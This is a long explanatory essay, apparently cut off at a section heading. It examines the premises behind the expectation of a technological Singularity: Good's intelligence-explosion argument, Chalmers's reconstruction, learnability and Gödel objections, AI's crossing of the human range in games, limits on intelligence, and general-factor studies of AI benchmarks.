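# The Singularity: what the expectation of smarter-than-human, self-improving AI assumes

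## The idea of the Singularity and the premises it needs

The Singularity is the expectation that machines will become more capable than humans at most intellectual work, including designing machines, and will then improve faster than people can follow. The statistician I. J. Good published the core argument in 1965. The science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge named it in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a mass readership in 2005. For most of that time academics paid it little attention, as the philosopher David Chalmers noted in *The Singularity* (2010), and people discussed it in internet forums, popular books and privately organised workshops. It has since become central to AI policy. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of today's AI, joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI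 research could set off an "intelligence explosion", as Stan reported in *The window for action may close* (2026).

### Good's argument and two later versions

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good called a machine ultraintelligent if it could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, and those machines would be better designers still. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He favoured building such a machine early, and opened the article by claiming that human survival depends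 on it.

Much of the argument follows from the definition, since a machine that beats people at everything must also beat them at machine design. The definition doesn't specify how much better the next machine would be or how long it would take to build. It also doesn't explain how to build the first one. In Good's view, that would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and he devoted much of the article to a theory of how groups of neurons store meaning.

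*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes several ways superhuman intelligence might arise: in computers, in large networks together with their users, in people with very close links to computers, or in people with biologically improved brains. Vinge expected any of these to speed up progress. Humans can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test them through animals' survival, and he argued that a mind running such simulations faster still would leave humans roughly as far behind as humans left other animals. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at a higher speed, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He did not think speed alone would be the interesting part, and he doubted that a very fast dog could reach any human insight in a thousand years of thinking. He also described how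 the Singularity might never happen. Engineers might prove unable to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, and performance would level off, leaving the world with very powerful computers that never "wake up".

Kurzweil's version is about technology as a whole. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes this to a "law of accelerating returns", by which evolution, with technology as its latest stage, uses the products of each stage to create the next and so keeps accelerating. Good imagined machines leaving people behind, but Kurzweil expects people to merge with them. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) predicts that brains will connect directly to AI by 2045. Morris's review of the book, also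 titled *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quotes a passage in which human minds expand "millions-fold" with the help of AI that can redesign itself, and Kurzweil calls this the core of his definition. His version still includes Good's loop. The New Republic's *The Prophet* quotes his prediction that AI development will speed up dramatically once humans are no longer involved.

### Three meanings of the word

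In the strict sense, a singularity is a point at which some quantity becomes infinite. Exponential growth never reaches such a point, since something that grows by 10% a year becomes enormous but is still finite on every date. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises as the quantity rises. If ability *x* grows according to dx/dt = kx², where k is a constant, then x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). The denominator reaches zero, and x becomes infinite, at the finite time t = 1/(kx₀).

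Chalmers gives an example drawn from the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose designers need two subjective years to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years.

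Physics rules out the infinite endpoint of such a curve. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that friction in finite natural systems usually slows this kind of growth into an S-curve long before the singular date. Nobody knows where that slowdown would begin for AI research. Genewein and colleagues also note that people now use "Singularity" for any very rapid rise of AI, including exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity. Kurzweil uses the word in this broader sense, since he expects growth rates to stay finite.

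The word can also mean the intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in ability in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster than the last. Chalmers regards Good's recursive process as the core sense. The term still applies if the process reaches a limit, so long as that limit is far above human ability. This sense is also separate from the speed example above, since a designer can become faster without becoming cleverer, or the reverse. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) usefully separates three terms. Recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems improving AI systems so that each gain helps to produce the next, is the mechanism. The intelligence explosion is the process, and the singularity is the hypothetical end state.

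The singularity can also mean a limit on foresight, the point at which, in Vinge's words, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Kurzweil relied on this sense when the writer Kevin Kelly criticised his book. *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006) explains that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can hardly see, and had nothing to do with infinity. This is a claim about observers as much as about machines. Forecasts could fail because of brain enhancement, without any AI explosion, and an explosion confined to chip design might leave much of life quite predictable.

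In 2026 several executives used the word without making any of these distinctions. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July that "we're now, like, in the singularity", ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). According to Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, Elon Musk had posted much the same on X three days earlier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in May that humanity was only in the singularity's "foothills". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that, as far as he knew, none of them had defined the term. He considered several possible definitions and judged that the world met none of them.

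### Chalmers's argument, step by step

Chalmers rebuilt Good's reasoning so that a critic has to say which step fails. He uses three labels. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

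1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will arrive before too long.

The time limits are deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Chalmers supports step 1 with the possibility of simulating a brain and the fact that unguided evolution produced human intelligence. For step 2, he argues that engineers will probably be able to extend whatever method produces AI, as they have extended nearly every program ever written. Step 3 is Good's loop, and it depends on the assumption that gains in intelligence bring proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

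A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Chalmers lists nuclear war and other disasters, shortages of energy or money, a lack of desire to continue, and deliberate prevention. He thought motives were the most likely obstacle, ahead of technical ones. People might choose not to build AI+, or AI+ systems might decline to build their successors.

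The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument as a talk. In a commentary on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, he complained that Chalmers never defined AI, AI+ or AI++, and that he attached the qualifier "absent defeaters" to every line. Chalmers answers the second complaint fairly well in his paper. He acknowledges that the conclusion would be empty if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, and he defines the term more narrowly. Under his definition, the argument could still be wrong in many ways, for instance if each generation of machines improves on the last by less and less. The complaint about definitions is stronger. Chalmers does define the three labels in the paper, but each definition compares amounts of intelligence, so the labels have a clear meaning only if one scale can rank a mouse, a person and a machine. Chalmers grants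 this and assumes such a scale for simplicity.

### How current AI systems learn

Most of the systems in the present debate are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A network contains a huge number of adjustable values, called weights, which start out more or less random. Engineers train the network instead of writing its rules by hand. They run examples through it, measure how far each output is from the target, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. With enough repetition, the network also starts to do well on inputs that were not among the examples.

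A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. It writes by repeatedly choosing one and adding it to the text. Developers usually start with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next fragment across an enormous collection of books, web pages and computer code. It learns grammar and facts because they help with prediction. Reinforcement learning generally comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The score can come from a person's judgement or from an automatic test, such as whether software runs correctly. After training, the model's weights normally stay fixed, however many people use it.

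An AI agent is a system, typically built around a language model, that acts in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, takes in the result, and chooses again until the job is finished. Researchers compare models and agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks.

### What "learns, reasons and grows on its own" contains

Popular accounts often describe the coming AI as one that learns, reasons and grows on its own. Each word covers more than one claim. A model learns during pretraining, but pretraining stops before anyone uses the product. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after that point, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts it among the things current systems lack. He told Business Insider that working with them is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", a remark that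 The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* repeats. Reasoning is drawing new conclusions through intermediate steps, and a system may do that well on a problem someone gives it without being able to tell which problems are worth choosing. A model may get better because a company bought more chips or because an earlier model improved its design, but only the second kind of growth is recursive self-improvement.

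"On its own" is the most ambiguous part. It might mean without human examples to learn from, without a human to check the answers, without a human to set the goal, or without chips, electricity and money from outside. A system can have one of these kinds of independence and lack the rest. Altman made a similar distinction in a 2025 essay, which Shivam quotes. He saw a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and added that this differs from a system updating its own code with complete autonomy.

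Separated out, the expectation has six premises. The table gives them in the order in which the following sections examine them.

| Premise | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Machines can reach human ability and need not stop there | Every version of the Singularity that runs through AI |
| Intelligence behaves like one quantity | Any claim that a machine is "more intelligent than humans" overall, including AI+ and AI++ |
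| Narrow gains add up to general ability, because developers add skills one by one or because learning one skill improves others | AI that surpasses people at most tasks |
| AI can learn and reason without human guidance | A cycle of improvement that does not have to wait for people |
| Past trends will continue | Forecast dates, and the expectation that AI will get as far as the start of an explosion |
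| Self-improvement speeds itself up | An intelligence explosion; infinite growth needs this premise to hold without limit |

No single conclusion needs all six premises. Human researchers could build AI that surpasses people at most tasks by steadily raising its performance in one field after another, without AI ever contributing to its own design. The economic effects could be very large even if the best systems stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper hardware and more efficient programs cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. If that held for ten years, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a thousand dollars. That calculation relies on the premise about trends but doesn't assume an explosion. The economist Noah Smith has come to doubt that the explosion is the right thing to argue about, as he writes in *Does it really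 matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* on his blog Noahpinion (November 2026).

An explosion does not require general ability. Chalmers shows this by restating his argument without the word "intelligence". Let G be some capacity, such as skill at programming AI systems. Absent defeaters, G will explode if people can build a system with more G than they have themselves, and if any increase in G brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to build systems with G. If each generation has 10% more G than the last, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. The starting system could even be well below human level overall, provided it can improve itself, though Chalmers was not sure that such a system is possible.

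Those other abilities do not necessarily rise too. Let H be an ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning. H explodes along with G only if the two are linked, but a weak link is enough. If a hundredfold gain in H requires a thousandfold gain in G, it takes 73 generations of 10% gains in G, instead of the 49 needed if H rose in proportion to G. The link can also be indirect. A machine that excels at AI research but knows nothing about medicine might build a separate machine that is an excellent doctor. Chalmers found such links plausible for science and much less so for happiness or wisdom, and he left open how strong they would be in artificial systems.

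## Can machines reach human ability, and would they stop there?

The premise that machines can reach human ability and need not stop there contains two separate claims. Proof that a machine can have human-level intelligence wouldn't show whether that level is close to the upper limit, and a program that beats everyone at chess doesn't show that anyone can build one that matches a person overall.

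### The arguments from emulation and evolution

Chalmers gives two arguments that human-level AI is possible, neither of which depends on a particular technology. The emulation argument starts from the brain:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

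A machine here is any system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of every other organ seem to. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Step 2 relies on the idea that a computer can simulate physical processes to any desired accuracy, so that simulating the brain's physics would work if nothing simpler did. Step 3 is nearly true by definition, since a system that behaves as people do also does the intelligent things people do.

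The weak point is the time limit in step 2. Knowing that a simulation is possible doesn't establish how hard it would be to build, and Chalmers's impression was that most neuroscientists found Kurzweil's dates for brain emulation too optimistic.

The evolutionary argument avoids that problem. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. A critic can reply that evolution needed enormous luck. This reply has some force, because any being that wonders about its origins must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on most habitable planets or on one in a trillion. Human evolution therefore shows that physical processes can produce human intelligence, but it is weaker evidence about how hard it is to produce.

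Both arguments are about behaviour. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block objected that even a perfect emulation of a brain might have no mind, because it could lack consciousness or understanding. Chalmers disagrees, but he also sets the objection aside by measuring intelligence only by what a system does. A machine that designs a working vaccine has the same effect on the world whether or not it experiences anything. To block the argument, a critic would have to show that something nonphysical influences human behaviour and that no artificial system could reproduce it. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this strong form, though he doesn't think the matter is entirely settled.

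When he published these arguments in 2010, he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. The case now depends much less on philosophy. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not general enough to count as human-level overall. They also report fairly broad agreement that today's methods need additions, such as continual learning. The remaining dispute is whether those missing abilities are within reach.

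### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mechanical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements of arithmetic unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this result to argue against AI in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. A computer that proves theorems follows mechanical rules, so there is a true statement it cannot prove. According to the argument, a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so the mathematician's mind is not equivalent to that computer or any other.

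The usual reply is that the mathematician may not be able to see that the unprovable statement is true. Gödel's theorem guarantees its truth only if the rules are consistent, and nobody is in a position to establish that for a system as complicated as a brain or a large neural network. People also contradict themselves, and the theorem doesn't apply to a reasoner whose rules are inconsistent.

Chalmers has a different answer, which works even if Lucas and Penrose are right about computers. Penrose thinks the brain is a physical mechanism that uses quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. If so, engineers could in principle build an artificial device that uses the same processes, and the idea of the Singularity doesn't require AI to be an ordinary computer. Chalmers gives a similar answer to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that the brain works by following rules for manipulating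 symbols but allowed that it might be another kind of mechanism, such as a network of simple connected units. Today's leading AI systems are networks of roughly that kind.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the obstacle they allege. Human-level language might be impossible to compute, possible to compute but only with an infeasible amount of computation, or feasible to compute but impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data. Penrose's argument is of the first kind. If it had practical consequences, they ought to appear in mathematics, yet the AI results of 2026 that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing.

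### Is human-like cognition too hard to learn?

Human-level AI could be possible in principle but unachievable in practice. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that human thought is computation, then try to prove that no feasible procedure could learn it from data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect samples of human behaviour in different situations and may use any machine learning method, present or future. She must find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, for which

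Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *s* is a situation and *n* is the length of its description. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation *s*. The fraction is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat that rate by a margin ε(*n*), which may be very small as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. She needs only a non-negligible probability of finding such a program.

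The proof is by contradiction and uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each sample in the problem is a string of bits paired with a single bit to predict. The samples are guaranteed to fit one of two cases: either a short, efficient program predicts the bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that this is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a reasonable time as the strings get longer. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Anyone could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the guarantee would imply that a perfect predictor exists, and if repeated attempts failed, there would almost certainly be none. That would solve the intractable problem, so Dr. Ingenia's method cannot exist.

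Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human in loose tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They also rule out building human cognition piece by piece, because if the pieces were feasible to learn and to assemble, the whole would be feasible too, which would contradict the theorem.

The flaw is in where the samples come from. In the informal argument they are records of human behaviour, but Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof allows any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including a cryptographic function designed to hide its pattern. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure, since chess players obey the rules of chess and speakers mostly obey grammar. The theorem therefore shows that no method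 can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It leaves open whether human behaviour is one of the hard patterns. Guerzhoy adds that the same reasoning would "prove" that no machine can learn the trivial task of sorting bright images from dark ones.

This defeats the proof and the argument against working piece by piece, which depends on it. It doesn't prove the opposite, and Guerzhoy notes that nobody has shown human behaviour to be learnable either. In a later paper he returns to evolution, arguing that if producing beings with human-level language were intractable, their appearance on Earth was an exponentially unlikely event, unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false. He finds it easier to doubt the assumption than to believe that such an unlikely event occurred, although the point about observers and lucky planets applies here too.

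Even a sound version of the theorem would apply only to copying human behaviour. A machine can surpass people at a task without acting as they do. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate.

### Why human level is an unlikely stopping point

Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because improving the emulation's accuracy only brings it closer to the original brain. Machine learning looks much more promising, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

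Progress would stop at human level only if people were already about as intelligent as anything can be, if there were no easy way to improve on human intelligence, or if the most intelligent thing people could create were exactly as intelligent as they are. Chalmers finds these possibilities implausible but doesn't exclude them. Human evolution gives no obvious reason to expect such a coincidence.

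Genewein and colleagues also list advantages that digital systems have over brains, all of which grow as computers improve. A language model can take in several books in seconds. More computing power can speed up its internal processing, and its working memory can be far larger than a person's. Engineers can move it to a better computer, or pause it and restart it later. They can also copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, whereas every new surgeon has to go through medical school. If a thousand copies work on different tasks, engineers can combine the adjustments from each copy's experience and apply them to all.

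Biology has some advantages too. Analog computation, which works with continuously varying signals, could in principle use less energy. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has also argued that people develop deep abstractions because they can communicate so little at a time, and that machines with fast connections may never need to. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human writing seems to give models some human abstractions, though they are unsure whether it gives them enough. They think a plateau at or near human level is unlikely, "at least" for groups of AI systems. The qualification is important because most of the advantages they list let systems run faster or in greater numbers, which is different from making each system more intelligent.

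### Thinking faster, in greater numbers, or better

A mind that runs ten times as fast does ten years of thinking in one year. Ten copies at normal speed can do the same only if the work can be divided. They could divide a long list of candidate drugs to screen, but they couldn't speed up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. Better thinking means finding an answer in fewer attempts, or finding one that extra time and extra copies would never have produced. Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at very high speed was meant to show that speed may not substitute for better thinking.

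Chess shows why better thinking matters as well as computing power. A program could in theory play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but there are far too many. Genewein and colleagues point out that just giving a brute-force search more computing power fails even in chess. Programs improved because they got better at judging positions and choosing which moves to examine.

Greater numbers of human-level systems may still be enough for superintelligence by one definition. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would meet it. That seems right for work that divides easily, but it is less certain for other work, because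 human organisations also gain from having members who know different things, and researchers don't yet know how far near-identical copies of one model can gain in the same way.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that all humans sit in a narrow band of intelligence, with Einstein and the "village idiot" close together and the mouse far below. On this view, AI would surpass the most intelligent humans soon after matching the least intelligent. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* compares this view with AI's record on particular skills, and in most of them AI took decades to cross the human range.

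Chess has the best data because players are rated on a common scale. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results, and human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest a person has reached. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) places a program at about 800 in 1957. The program Rybka reached 2902 in 2006, so programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human rating. IBM's Deep Blue had defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558. Under the Elo formula, a person rated 2882 would be expected to score about 2% of the points against it. That figure is rough because people and programs mostly earn their ratings against different opponents, but the gap is clearly very large.

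Go programs played better than human beginners by 1987 but didn't reach the top of the human range until 2017, a span that Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, counts as more than 30 years. Progress was much faster near the end, when programs went from never having beaten a professional to defeating the champion Lee Sedol in six months (Slate Star Codex, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, 2017). Someone who watched only professional games would have seen a sudden improvement and missed the decades of slower progress before it.

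Other skills vary more. Programs took about 38 years to go from beginner to champion level at draughts, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). They took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at recognising the contents of photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

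These figures count against the idea that AI must pass quickly through the human range in every skill. They are weaker evidence about AI in general, because most of the well-documented cases are board games. The time AI takes to cross that range also depends on how many people worked on the problem and how fast their computers were, not only on how far apart the worst and best humans are. AI Impacts notes that harmful mutations could make human abilities vary widely, much as breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, so a wide range wouldn't show how hard it is to improve on the best humans.

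More recent crossings have been quick but are harder to date. ConceptARC is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. Wikipedia's *Progress in artificial intelligence* reports that earlier models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, got about 60% right in most categories, against 91% for people. In research from 2025, models scored above 77% and people 73%. The models had improved by some 17 points, but the measured human level had also fallen by 18, and a model on 77% would still have been behind people scoring 91%. Whether AI has crossed the human range in a skill can depend heavily on which people took the test and how researchers marked it.

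Software has no equivalent of an Elo rating. Genewein and colleagues cite two feats from 2026: converting a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. No individual programmer could have done either in the same time. But the conversion is mainly evidence of speed, since a team of people could have done it given long enough. Proofs of conjectures that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove are better evidence that machine thinking can surpass human thinking in quality.

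### Limits that would bind any intelligence

Physics limits every computer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only so much information. These limits still allow machines to go well beyond human ability. Nerve signals, for example, travel at around 100 metres per second at best, about three million times slower than light.

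Logic and mathematics impose other limits. Gödel's theorem applies to superintelligent computers as well as ordinary ones, and no program can decide for every program whether it will ever finish. Other problems are solvable in principle but take far too long. A brute-force search through every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ steps, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. Complexity theorists believe that many important problems have no fast general solution, though they haven't proved it. Genewein and colleagues note that such results often concern the worst case, and that good approximate methods frequently do far better in practice. A superintelligence could discover more of these methods, so this limit is looser than the formula suggests.

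Prediction is also limited, because in a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny error in measuring the present grows exponentially. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a useful forecast by only about ten days, and measurements a million times more precise extend it by about twenty. Intelligence can improve the model and the choice of measurements, but it can't supply information that nobody has collected. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts that such limits are real but concludes that they put little meaningful upper bound on AI, which might master fields that are now too hard for people. That is plausible for politics or business, where nobody knows how close the best human forecasters are to the limit, but not for forecasting the weather on a particular afternoon next year.

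Experiments on living things, economies and societies happen in real time unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace them. Suppose a research project takes ten years, five spent thinking and five spent waiting for results. A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster would still need five years and two days. Adding copies of the researcher helps if the experiments can run side by side, and better thinking helps more, because a better researcher might need fewer experiments. Building things also takes time. Genewein and colleagues caution that such general limits rarely settle whether a particular achievement, such as curing ageing, is possible.

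### How much room there is above the best humans

Machines probably have the most room to surpass people in activities with an enormous number of possible solutions and a quick way to compare them. Chess programs are rated almost 700 points above the human record, and AI Impacts knows of no particular upper bound. Mathematics, programming and much of engineering design have the same features but far more possible solutions, of which people have explored only a small fraction.

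Draughts, by contrast, leaves little room for improvement. Researchers worked out in 2007 how either side can always force a draw, so no future program can do better against a perfect opponent, although AI Impacts (2020) notes that it could still get better at beating weak ones. Naming the objects in ordinary photographs probably leaves little room too, because people who can see the picture clearly already get most of them right. Long-range forecasts of chaotic systems probably also leave little room, but because everyone does badly at them and no amount of intelligence would help much.

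Medicine and the social sciences fall somewhere in between. A superhuman scientist might have far better ideas about which drug to test, but testing whether it prevents heart attacks over ten years could still take ten years. Persuasion, leadership and political judgement have no agreed scale on which to look for a ceiling. Even a low ceiling limits only the quality of each piece of work, not its speed or volume. An AI that only matched the best radiologist might still read every scan in a country on the day it was taken.

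## Is intelligence a single quantity?

Chess players and chess programs share one rating scale, so it is fairly easy to say when programs overtook people. Saying that an AI is "more intelligent than humans" requires a scale that covers chess, medicine, conversation and everything else people use their minds for. Chalmers assumed such a scale for simplicity. His definition of AI+ requires only that the scale put intelligences in order. Distances on the scale must also be meaningful for AI++, because its definition compares one gap in intelligence with another. His step from AI+ to AI++ also relies on proportional gains, which make sense only if one system can be, say, 10% more intelligent than another.

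### Two definitions of machine intelligence

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a very general scale of intelligence. They imagined giving an agent every task that a computer could generate. Each task consists of an environment that reacts to what the agent does and a rule that turns events into a numerical reward. The agent's score is the sum of its average rewards on all the tasks, each multiplied by that task's weight. Genewein and colleagues explain that simpler tasks, meaning those that a shorter program can describe, count for more. In the standard formula, each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a task halves the task's weight.

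The weights can decide which agent ranks higher. Suppose there are only two tasks, and the complicated one takes two more bits to describe, so it counts a quarter as much as the simple one. Program A earns 0.9 of the possible reward on the simple task and 0.2 on the complicated one, while program B earns 0.6 and 0.7. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A scores 0.76 and B scores 0.62. With equal weights, B scores higher, 0.65 to 0.55.

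A preference for simple tasks is not neutral, because simplicity is measured by program length, which depends on the programming language. Chess is a very simple task in a language that has a built-in command for it. Changing the language alters all the lengths by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount can be large enough to change how real systems rank.

Nobody can calculate a Legg-Hutter score exactly, because the list of tasks is infinite and no general procedure finds the shortest program for each. Genewein and colleagues use the definition only as a guide, and suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest. Restricting the tasks can also change how agents rank. AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score by definition, might do worse than a large language model on a particular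 set of benchmarks. It is certain to do better only once the set of tasks is broad enough.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed. As Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Chollet argued that a benchmark measures skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. If two players start with the same knowledge, and one reaches a certain chess rating after a thousand games while the other needs a million, they are equally good at chess, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

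Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, relate this to psychologists' distinction between crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skill) and fluid intelligence (flexible reasoning about new problems). They see no principled way to weigh one against the other. Which matters more depends on the question. An employer who needs tax returns checked has little reason to care how many examples the system learned from, but researchers keep encountering problems with few examples to learn from.

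### How to find a general factor

Psychologists can test whether one scale fits the data, instead of choosing the weights themselves. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Later researchers found the same pattern in many populations and sets of tests. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores, typically 40–60% in human tests, according to Krakauer.

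The usual calculation starts by rescaling each test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, variance being a measure of how widely scores spread. Two tests then contain two units of variance between them. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from one test-taker to another. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or anyone could increase the variance just by using bigger weights. For two tests *x* and *y* with a positive correlation *r*, the best choice is (*x* + *y*)/√2, and its variance is

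(1 + 1 + 2*r*)/2 = 1 + *r*.

For two tests with correlation *r*, the first component is the sum of the standardized scores, and it explains (1 + *r*)/2 of the total variance. A correlation of 0.8 gives a share of 90%. A correlation of zero still gives 50%, so a factor that explains half the variance in two tests is not evidence that they measure anything in common. With five uncorrelated tests, the first component explains 20%.

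Krakauer applied this method to AI, treating language models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. He had complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming problems and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the total variance (4.50 of 5 units). Five tests would give the same result if every pair correlated at 0.875.

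### The general factor in AI benchmarks

Larger studies also find one dominant factor, though usually a weaker one. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, whose earlier work Krakauer cites, analysed 591 models and described what they found as general achievement instead of general intelligence, because it resembled crystallised intelligence much more than fluid. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used ten widely reported benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) tested every model in its sample on the same 109,564 questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) took a much larger sample from a public leaderboard of open models.

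| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance in the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | almost 70% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance that the factors explain |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods and Kearns's figure leaves out the variance specific to each test. Krumdick and colleagues point out that most of the thousands of models on the leaderboard Kearns used are adaptations of a small number of base models, so the 4,395 models amount to far fewer independent cases.

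Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared benchmarks in pairs. The median rank correlation across pairs was 0.73, so two benchmarks usually rank the same models in a similar order. Agreement was almost as strong between different kinds of benchmark, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as within one kind (0.79). However, some pairs had as few as five models in common, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of releases will tend to agree, since almost any test will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025.

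### What the common factor might reflect

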